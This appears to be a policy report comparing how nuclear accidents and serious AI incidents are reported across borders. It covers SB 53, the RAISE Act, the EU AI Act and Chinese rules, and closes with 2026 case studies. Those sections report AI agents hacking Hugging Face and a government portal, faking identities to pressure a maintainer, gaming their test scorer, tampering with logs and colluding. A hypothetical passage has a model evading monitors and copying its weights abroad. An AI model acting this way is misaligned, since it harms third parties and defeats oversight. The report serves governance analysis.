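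The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, publicly disclosed the problem at the first two stations. Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business, The Moscow Times reported. His legal argument had some basis, because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. Zerbo had publicly reported that a government was not supplying information, as WHO did with Tanzania the same year.

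The IAEA also contacted Russia, which answered that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful purposes, and that radiation in the region was at its natural level. The first argument is weak if the missile contained a reactor, because the convention also covers military reactors. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and four other nuclear powers also pledged to report all accidents, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency interpreted in a 2006 legal overview as including those at military facilities. Russia has a stronger case if the device was only a radioactive battery, because the convention covers such batteries in spacecraft but does not mention missiles. Later in August, Russia's weather service reported short-lived radioactive substances that point to a reactor.

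Russia's argument about radiation levels is more convincing, because nothing suggests that the release endangered another country. Norway detected a tiny amount of radioactive iodine in the days after the explosion but could not link the two.

### Fukushima in 2011: fast reports, slow ratings

Japan did not try to hide the Fukushima accident. On 11 March 2011 the second tsunami wave reached the plant at 15:36 and cut off its power. The operator, TEPCO, telephoned the national regulator at 15:42 and reported at 16:45 that it could no longer inject cooling water into two reactors. The IAEA gives these times in its technical report on the accident. The agency published its first statement on 11 March, using information from Japanese officials.

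Some people near the plant had to wait longer for information. TEPCO tried to reach Namie, one of the closest towns, by fax, mobile phone and satellite phone, but could not get through. On 13 March its staff went there to explain the situation. By then, readers in Vienna had been following the official bulletins for two days.

The reports were prompt but not always accurate. At 22:10 on the first evening, TEPCO told officials that water still covered the fuel in reactor 1. The water was below the top of the fuel, but the gauge gave a false reading because it was not designed for such conditions. A government that passed this message on in good faith would have misled everyone who received it.

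Japan raised its INES rating of the Fukushima accident slowly, from a provisional 4 on 12 March 2011 to 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. France's regulator had publicly suggested a 6 by 15 March. The low early ratings made Japan's public statements look less credible, but they did not hold back the evacuation, which Japan had extended to 20 km by the evening of 12 March.

Neighbouring countries complained too. In April, TEPCO released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea objected that Japan had not told it beforehand. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Does the Radiation from Japan Violate International Law* argues that Japan was more open to criticism for how it informed its neighbours than for the radiation that reached them.

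Critics faulted the IAEA for mostly repeating what Japan told it. Its Director General at the time, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked Japan for better information and flew to Tokyo within a week. The agency did not forecast how the accident might develop, although governments with citizens in Japan badly wanted it to.

The action plan that IAEA members endorsed in September 2011 addressed this by calling for such forecasts, including for the public, but it gave the agency no new right to demand information. Amano had proposed that IAEA experts review one reactor in ten, chosen at random, within three years, but the final plan only encouraged countries to invite reviews. The plan also called on governments to consider amending the Early Notification Convention, but the convention's text has not changed.

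### Nuclear sites in war zones

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site in February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, a week later. They left Chernobyl after five weeks but still held Zaporizhzhia at the end of 2025. From the invasion to October 2025, the IAEA published a statement on the war about every four days.

The IAEA can make these statements even if no one has notified it of an accident. It gets information from Ukraine's regulator and from its own staff, who have been at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022 and at Ukraine's other nuclear plants since early 2023. Ukraine has agreed to their presence, and at Zaporizhzhia they also need Russia's cooperation. The agency's governing bodies have passed resolutions supporting this work, and the 2011 plan supports informing the public.

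As a result, the public hears about near misses that would not require notification under the convention. On 23 September 2025, Zaporizhzhia lost its last external power line and had to rely on diesel generators for a month to cool its fuel. The IAEA reported on the outage throughout and helped arrange a local ceasefire for repairs. When a drone pierced the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor in February 2025, IAEA staff heard the explosion and the agency published a statement within hours.

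The IAEA reported that the shelter was damaged and radiation levels were normal, but did not say whose drone it was. It generally avoids assigning blame for attacks. This is frustrating, but probably necessary to keep its staff at a plant under Russian control. Even so, those staff have sometimes had to wait weeks to see particular rooms or rooftops.

Occupation also makes it unclear which country must report an accident. Ukraine owns the Zaporizhzhia plant and Russia controls it, so each could say that the other should report. IAEA staff are on site, so the world would probably find out even if neither country reported it.

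The agency had less evidence in Iran. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency reported no rise in radiation outside them, based on information from Iran's regulator and measurements in neighbouring countries. Its inspectors could not examine the damage, and they left the country in July, when Iran suspended cooperation. Monitors abroad could still have detected a large release, but not contamination that stayed inside a damaged building.

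### How often governments have used the convention

There appears to be no public count of formal notifications under the convention. Reports on USIE are not public. Some concern events the convention does not cover, so a report there does not show that a government considered itself legally required to send it.

No government reported the 2017 and 2020 releases under the convention, and Russia expressly denied that the convention applied to Nyonoksa. Japan immediately informed the IAEA about Fukushima, the accident since 1986 that most clearly called for notification, but whether this counts as formally invoking the convention depends on the definition used. A low number of formal notifications would not by itself mean that governments break the rules, because very few accidents threaten people across a border.

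### Would a stricter treaty have worked?

Defenders of the convention can reply that governments would not have joined a stricter one, and the history of nuclear safety law gives them some support. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that people had suggested binding safety rules for nuclear power since the 1960s, but governments generally preferred recommendations. Even after Chernobyl, governments took eight years to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, kept its scope narrow, and relied on peer review to enforce it. When Switzerland proposed strengthening that convention after Fukushima, opponents including the United States and Russia blocked the amendment, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

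But those disputes were largely about safety standards, which can require expensive changes to power plants. A duty to answer the IAEA's questions within 24 hours would cost very little. About 200 parties have accepted a similar duty to answer WHO, more than have joined the nuclear convention. Some governments would have resisted more strongly because nuclear questions can touch on weapons, as at Nyonoksa, but most probably would not have stayed out of the convention for this reason.

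A right to inspect would be harder to obtain, and perhaps harder to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, allows any member to demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

The IAEA can also put some pressure on governments without a new treaty, by publishing which countries it has asked about an unexplained release and which have replied. In 2020, the names of the 37 countries that denied any knowledge became public within about a week of the first reports, so any false denial among them is on record.

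## Where do confidential AI incident reports go, and can they cross a border?

In California, New York and China, companies report serious AI incidents to a domestic authority, and no reporting law there requires that authority to tell another country. In the European Union, national authorities must tell the European Commission, so a report can cross a border within the Union. EU law also allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to share confidential reports with some regulators outside the Union. None of these laws creates a duty like the IAEA's to forward a report to every government.

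### Four reporting duties

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

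The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Serious incidents |
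| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the widest disruption |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems |
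| Secrecy | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law | Confidential under Article 78 | Confidential under Article 78 |
| What the authority publishes | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No duty to publish incidents | No duty to publish incidents |
| Onward sharing at home | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Within the EU | National authorities must tell the Commission |
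| Sharing abroad | Not on the list of recipients | Unclear | Permitted under conditions | Permitted under conditions |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |

### What counts as an incident in California and New York

The two states use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

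1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

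"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

Only the fourth kind of incident covers near misses. If an AI agent broke into a foreign company's servers and caused $200 million of damage but hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it in either state, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk was materially higher, much as a government decides for itself whether a nuclear release could matter abroad.

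The penalties for hiding an incident are small. A large developer faces at most $1 million in California, and in New York at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

### California's list of recipients

SB 53 allows, but does not require, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients includes no foreign government or international organisation. Courts often read such lists as complete, so the office would have a weak legal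 case for sending a report to the British government.

The obvious way for a report to reach another country is therefore through the US federal government. SB 53 doesn't prohibit a federal agency that has received a report from passing it to an ally, but it doesn't require the agency to do so.

An urgent report may take longer to reach anyone who understands AI. The 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority, which can be a police force. This makes sense if the police can protect whoever is in danger, but the law does not clearly require the developer to tell the Office of Emergency Services at the same time.

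Journalists cannot obtain the reports through the public records law because the reports are exempt from it. The exemption does not expressly forbid the office from warning the public about a particular incident, but SB 53 has no procedure for doing so. The law provides for only one publication, a yearly summary to the legislature and the governor, starting on 1 January 2027. The summary must combine incidents and leave out names and anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summaries will probably be rather vague, because so few companies train frontier models that a detailed description would often reveal which one was involved, even without a name.

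Information can enter California more easily than it can leave. The state's reporting portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Nothing in SB 53 limits this to Californians, so an engineer in Brazil could report an incident there. However, Cal OES must review only the developers' reports and may ignore the rest.

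### New York's undefined "governmental entities"

New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The law doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether it includes foreign governments. When deciding whether to share a report, the office may consider factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

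The text is probably broad enough to let the office share reports abroad, though a cautious office would ask the federal government first. One clause could be read as ruling this out. It keeps a report exempt from New York's freedom of information law after the office passes it on, which would be unnecessary for a foreign ministry because the law does not cover foreign ministries. But the law does not cover federal agencies either, and it would be odd to exclude those.

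New York has two practical advantages over California. Its office can make rules, so it could itself settle what the term means. The office also belongs to a department that supervises the New York branches of foreign banks, so the department has experience dealing with regulators abroad. Until the law takes effect, no one can tell whether the office will use that experience for AI.

The states also have different rules on sharing documents that might give earlier warning. Both require large developers to submit regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they have found from using their models internally. New York's office is allowed to pass these summaries on, but California's list of permitted transfers, which covers incident reports and whistleblower reports, does not mention them.

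### The missing federal step

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress are not law, so they do not yet require any federal agency to collect incident reports or warn a foreign government. A duty to warn foreign governments would fit most naturally in federal law, because the US Constitution leaves most foreign relations to the federal government.

Both states would let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state office accepts the federal rule as at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's law doesn't require copies, so its office might stop receiving reports from developers that follow the federal rule.

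A federal law could also weaken the system. Cooley notes that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did that without creating a federal reporting duty, these reports might not go to any American authority.

### Where reports land in the European Union

Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. A court could still draw its own conclusions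 from the facts in the report.

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they are following the Act, sets deadlines for those that sign it. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies that have not signed must still report without undue delay, but it is harder to establish when they are late.

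Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale) of the country where it occurred. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the provider may meet it by filing an incomplete initial report.

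The EU's rules on reporting serious AI incidents were expected to apply from August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). But the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the new date for most stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, based on the provisional agreement.

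*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts Article 73 as already in force. Both descriptions can be right, because Article 73 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems. But a duty to report on high-risk systems has little to apply to until the rules on those systems take effect, so probably few companies, if any, have to file under it yet.

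### What other EU governments learn

An authority that receives an Article 73 report must take appropriate measures within seven days. It must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. This is the only firm duty in these laws to send an AI incident report beyond the country that first received it.

Article 73 does not expressly oblige the Commission to tell the other 26 governments. It refers to the EU's product safety rules, under which national authorities use a shared rapid alert system. Legislators designed that system for goods such as toys and phone chargers, where an alert usually follows a recall or a ban. It is unclear how much other governments would learn through it about an AI incident that led to neither.

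Other governments have a clearer right to information after an investigation. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules and that the problem extends beyond its own territory, it must tell the Commission and all member states what it found and what it ordered the company to do. If a high-risk system follows the rules but is still dangerous, the country must inform them all immediately. These duties are useful, but an investigation can take a long time, and the same system may be running in other countries in the meantime.

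Under the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority if they also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and policing. The AI Office took over the supervision of these systems on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

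The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American company with its representative in Ireland sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, and the tool illegally rejects older applicants in Portugal, the AI Office would have to tell Ireland. The reporting clause does not require it to tell Portugal, though it could and probably would. Under the ordinary Article 73 route, Portugal would have received the report first.

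### How the EU can act without a company's report

The Commission can act before a company files a report. If a scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can also complain to a national authority.

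These rules serve a similar purpose to WHO's right to use unofficial sources, but the Commission has stronger powers to enforce them. WHO can only ask a government for an answer, whereas the Commission can fine a company that gives a false one. For systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the Commission can also inspect premises and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. These powers apply to companies that do business in the EU and would be of little use against a foreign government that stayed silent.

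When the AI Office finds that one of those companies has broken the rules, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty. It does not have to publish the incident reports that led to the decision. A serious incident in which nobody broke a rule could therefore stay confidential indefinitely, even though other countries might learn a good deal from it.

### Sharing reports outside the EU

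Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It also contains the clearest permission in any of these laws to share such information abroad. The Commission and member states may exchange it with regulators in non-EU countries when necessary, provided they have an arrangement with those countries that guarantees adequate confidentiality and the exchange is consistent with international and trade agreements.

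The EU and Japan, for example, could agree in advance on how each would protect the other's confidential reports. The EU could then send Japan a report within hours of an incident. Without an agreement, officials would first have to remove the confidential parts, which could take days and might cut technical details that Japan needed.

The permission mentions regulatory authorities of other countries, but not international organisations. It is also hard to apply to a country that has no AI regulator. But Article 78 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so it does not ban public alerts.

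The reports' format may also help. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) tried to align the EU's incident monitoring with the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible. Authorities elsewhere that use the OECD's categories could then compare an EU report with their own more easily.

### China's route to Beijing

China handles many AI incidents through its cybersecurity rules. Under national reporting measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, an ordinary network operator has four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator. The provincial regulator then has one hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator, about the most serious incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the body that supervises them.

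A grave report should therefore reach Beijing within five hours, whereas a company in California has up to 15 days to tell the state. This comparison makes China's system look somewhat better than it is, because its measures cover disrupted networks, stolen data and similar harm. A company might have no duty under them to report a model that deceived its developer but damaged nothing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require illegal content to be reported to the authorities, but that is a different problem.

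China's national emergency plan, published in February 2025, lists AI safety risks alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Officials therefore have a reason to prepare for an AI emergency, but the plan does not give other countries a right to be told about one.

China's reporting measures send information up to the national government and contain no provisions on foreign recipients. Separate rules from 2021 forbid people and organisations to share information about undisclosed software vulnerabilities with anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a serious flaw in the software around an AI system could therefore break the law by telling a foreign government before the flaw was public. The 2021 rules probably do not cover a model's dangerous behaviour when no software flaw is involved, and they do not stop the Chinese government from sharing what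 it knows.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Most other governments have few incident reports to send. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. As of July 2026, they had recorded 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 cases where they looked for such a rule and found none.

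Even 27 is a generous count, because it includes recommendations as well as duties, and six of the provisions only promise or allow for a reporting system that does not yet operate. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence, and two of those are EU provisions. The third requires Brazilian courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

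Eight countries had no reporting duty of any kind: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own but are subject to the EU's. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required companies that build AI models to report serious incidents.

Some countries use reporting channels that they built for something else. India uses its cyber incident system, and two sets of guidelines set a six-hour limit for reporting. South Korea has a binding AI law, but the country's reporting provision is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. Officials already know how to use these channels, but an AI incident that involves no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment may not trigger a report.

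The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by a China-based organisation with foreign contributors, reaches a similar result by a different method. It assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also identifies the exchange of risk information across borders as a particularly evident gap.

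These gaps affect the country receiving a warning as well as the one sending it. WHO has a focal point to call in each country, but if California had permission to warn Peru about an AI incident, it would first have to work out whom to call. Schwab and colleagues also found that no provision in their sample creates a body to combine reports from different companies. If the same failure appeared in three companies' models, each company could report its part correctly and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

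### A hypothetical escape to Brazil

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company in San Francisco finds that its newest model has hidden its activity from the company's monitors and copied its own weights to a rented server in Brazil. Nobody has been hurt. The company sells the model in New York and the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. It accepts that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

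The company must report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. It should also report to the AI Office by 6 March if it treats the event as a serious cybersecurity breach. The copy is on a server in Brazil, but none of these laws requires the company to tell the Brazilian government. The company might contact the server's owner.

Several officials could choose to warn Brazil. California could tell the US federal government, which could then tell Brazil. If each step happened half the time, Brazil would hear this way in one case out of four. New York could warn Brazil if it decided that Brazil is a "governmental entity". The Commission could share the confidential report if it had a suitable arrangement with a Brazilian regulator.

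If nobody does any of this and nothing leaks, the first public sign of the incident could be the yearly summaries from California and New York. These would come out in January 2028 at the earliest, ten months after the company found the copy, and might not mention Brazil.

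## How did other countries learn of the serious AI incidents of 2026?

Other countries learned of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 mostly from company statements and the news. Only one of the four cases below is known to involve a company warning a foreign government before the public heard. That company emailed a public inbox 83 days after the event.

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.
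- Also in July, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, acted against real people and organisations. One of them tried to get malicious code into a real software project.
- In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance.
- OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government. These discoveries may not count as an AI incident at all, since nobody is known to have suffered harm.

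| | Hugging Face | UK test | Medicare statistics | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | July, exact dates unknown | 19 June, Australian time | Unknown |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, by 16 July | AISI, 28 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI and Anthropic, date unknown |
| US authority told | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, date unknown |
| Another government told | Unknown | The UK ran the test; others unknown | Australia, 10 September | Unknown |
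| Made public | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July | By AISI, no later than 6 August | By Australia's prime minister, 24 September | By the press, early December; by the companies, 5 December |
| Time until public | 3 days after the break-in ended | At most 9 days after detection | 97 days after the event | Unknown |

### Hugging Face found the break-in itself

Hugging Face is based in New York, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, so the attacker and the victim were both American companies. But developers around the world publish and download models on its platform, so other governments had good reason to want the details.

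On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's later technical report describes how the two companies discovered they were investigating the same event. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

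OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about them, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. On 6 July, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw they had used. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests the next day. The software industry has an established practice of reporting flaws to whoever can fix them, but not of reporting that a company's agents are behaving dangerously.

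In its statement of 21 July and two updates that month, OpenAI (2026) named the companies and advisers it was working with and said it was notifying the owners of other affected services directly. It did not mention telling any government. When other AI executives demanded more information, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

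Foreign governments could read OpenAI's statement at the same time as everyone else. That was quick compared with the outbreaks and radioactive releases described in earlier sections, but OpenAI alone decided what the statement contained.

### The British institute reported its own failure

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems (AISI's *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had published an account by 6 August, and Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) summarised it for civil servants. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no resulting harm (Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer project's maintainer into accepting its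 code.

AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis in October, with AISI's appearing on 23 October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both analyses explained an incident that had already been public for more than two months.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a government reporting its own accident. The institute had some advantages over a company: it held the logs, had no customers to lose, needed only its own government's permission to publish, and exists to find out what AI models may do wrong. There is little reason to expect a business facing lawsuits to report as quickly.

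It is unknown whether the UK warned any other government before publishing, or in which country the maintainer lives.

### Australia heard through a public inbox

The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline because the Australian government has published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline in Australian time. The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. Many other accounts date the entry to 18 June because it was still that day in California.

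OpenAI found the access while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. It used an address for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September.

The agency began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. That day it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

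Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later, Australian time, at a press conference in New York. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported it to readers abroad the same day.

The 97 days from the event to the announcement divide into three periods:

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 |
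| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the public announcement | 14 |

Albanese blamed OpenAI for taking far too long. He had good reason, since the company could have sent a short warning in August. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a full account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But Australia was mostly responsible for the last fourteen days of the delay. An email about a break-in at a government health website went unopened for a day and a half, which was too long.

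The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. A government that has suffered an incident may want to control when the news comes out almost as much as the company that caused it does.

OpenAI's first report was also wrong on an important point. OpenAI said in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said that the model had retrieved credentials and internal files as well as statistics, according to the passages reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Early reports are often mistaken, as TEPCO's was on the first evening at Fukushima, but this one came four weeks after OpenAI recorded the incident, so haste is a poor excuse for the error.

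OpenAI's models had reached the sites of three other Australian agencies. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. OpenAI said it told the institute last because the activity there fell below its threshold for disclosure, but did not say what the threshold was. The models seemed to have downloaded only public data, although they had tried and failed to get past access controls.

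Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions that by 10 October the company had given notice of a sixth government site.

The seriousness of the Medicare access is still disputed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, examined archived copies of the portal and found that some of the data may have been open to any visitor, though that would not explain the credentials. By early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which outsiders would need to settle the question.

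### Washington knew about the cryptographic weaknesses

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government confidentially that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and state secrets. The public learned of this in early December, when The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause the research. The agency also wanted only a small team, coordinating with it, to do any further work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

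On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

This case most resembles a confidential notification, although the warning came from companies rather than a government. It is not known when the companies found the weaknesses, when they told the US government, or whether anyone has told America's allies. Other countries' banks and ministries use much of the same cryptography, so they have a strong interest in finding out. Delaying publication for security reasons is compatible with privately warning a trusted government.

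The recipient, the NSA, protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones. Unlike a health ministry or nuclear regulator, it can therefore have a reason to keep a weakness secret from other countries. No public evidence shows that this has affected its conduct in this case.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure and warned against assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives some time to prepare, but only to the governments that know about the problem.

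### Legal reports and international bodies

There is no public record of any company reporting these events under California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. Both laws keep reports confidential, so companies may have filed reports that were never made public.

It is also doubtful that the laws required a report. If the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to tell California within 15 days, or by about 4 August if the 15 days began on 20 July. Nobody died or was injured, so its classification would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

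The agents' behavior was arguably serious enough that OpenAI had to report it under SB 53. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents spent days trying to trick the system that scored their test, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could respond that cheating on a test falls far short of a catastrophe, and under SB 53 the company makes that judgement first.

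In the EU, OpenAI could argue that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to sell. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part, though the agents in the test ran without the released model's usual safeguards.

California's first anonymised summary, due on 1 January 2027, may give a hint.

No international body is known to have received a report, asked a government for verification or issued an alert in any of the four cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council in New York on 23 September, the same day, local time, that Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach there. A briefing by a company's chief executive is not a substitute for a notification, and it is not established whether anyone raised the breach at the briefing.

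### Victims, investigators and courts

Hugging Face detected its intruder because it had a capable security team. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it. Relying on victims to detect intrusions works best for organisations with capable security teams, which need the least help. Even Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to establish whose agents had broken in.

Its disclosure may also have helped Australia. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its older runs, where it found the Medicare access. Without the disclosure, OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July might still have led to that search, but Australia might never have learned of the access.

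The fullest outside investigation came from METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits that study the risks of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact the report, but they stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

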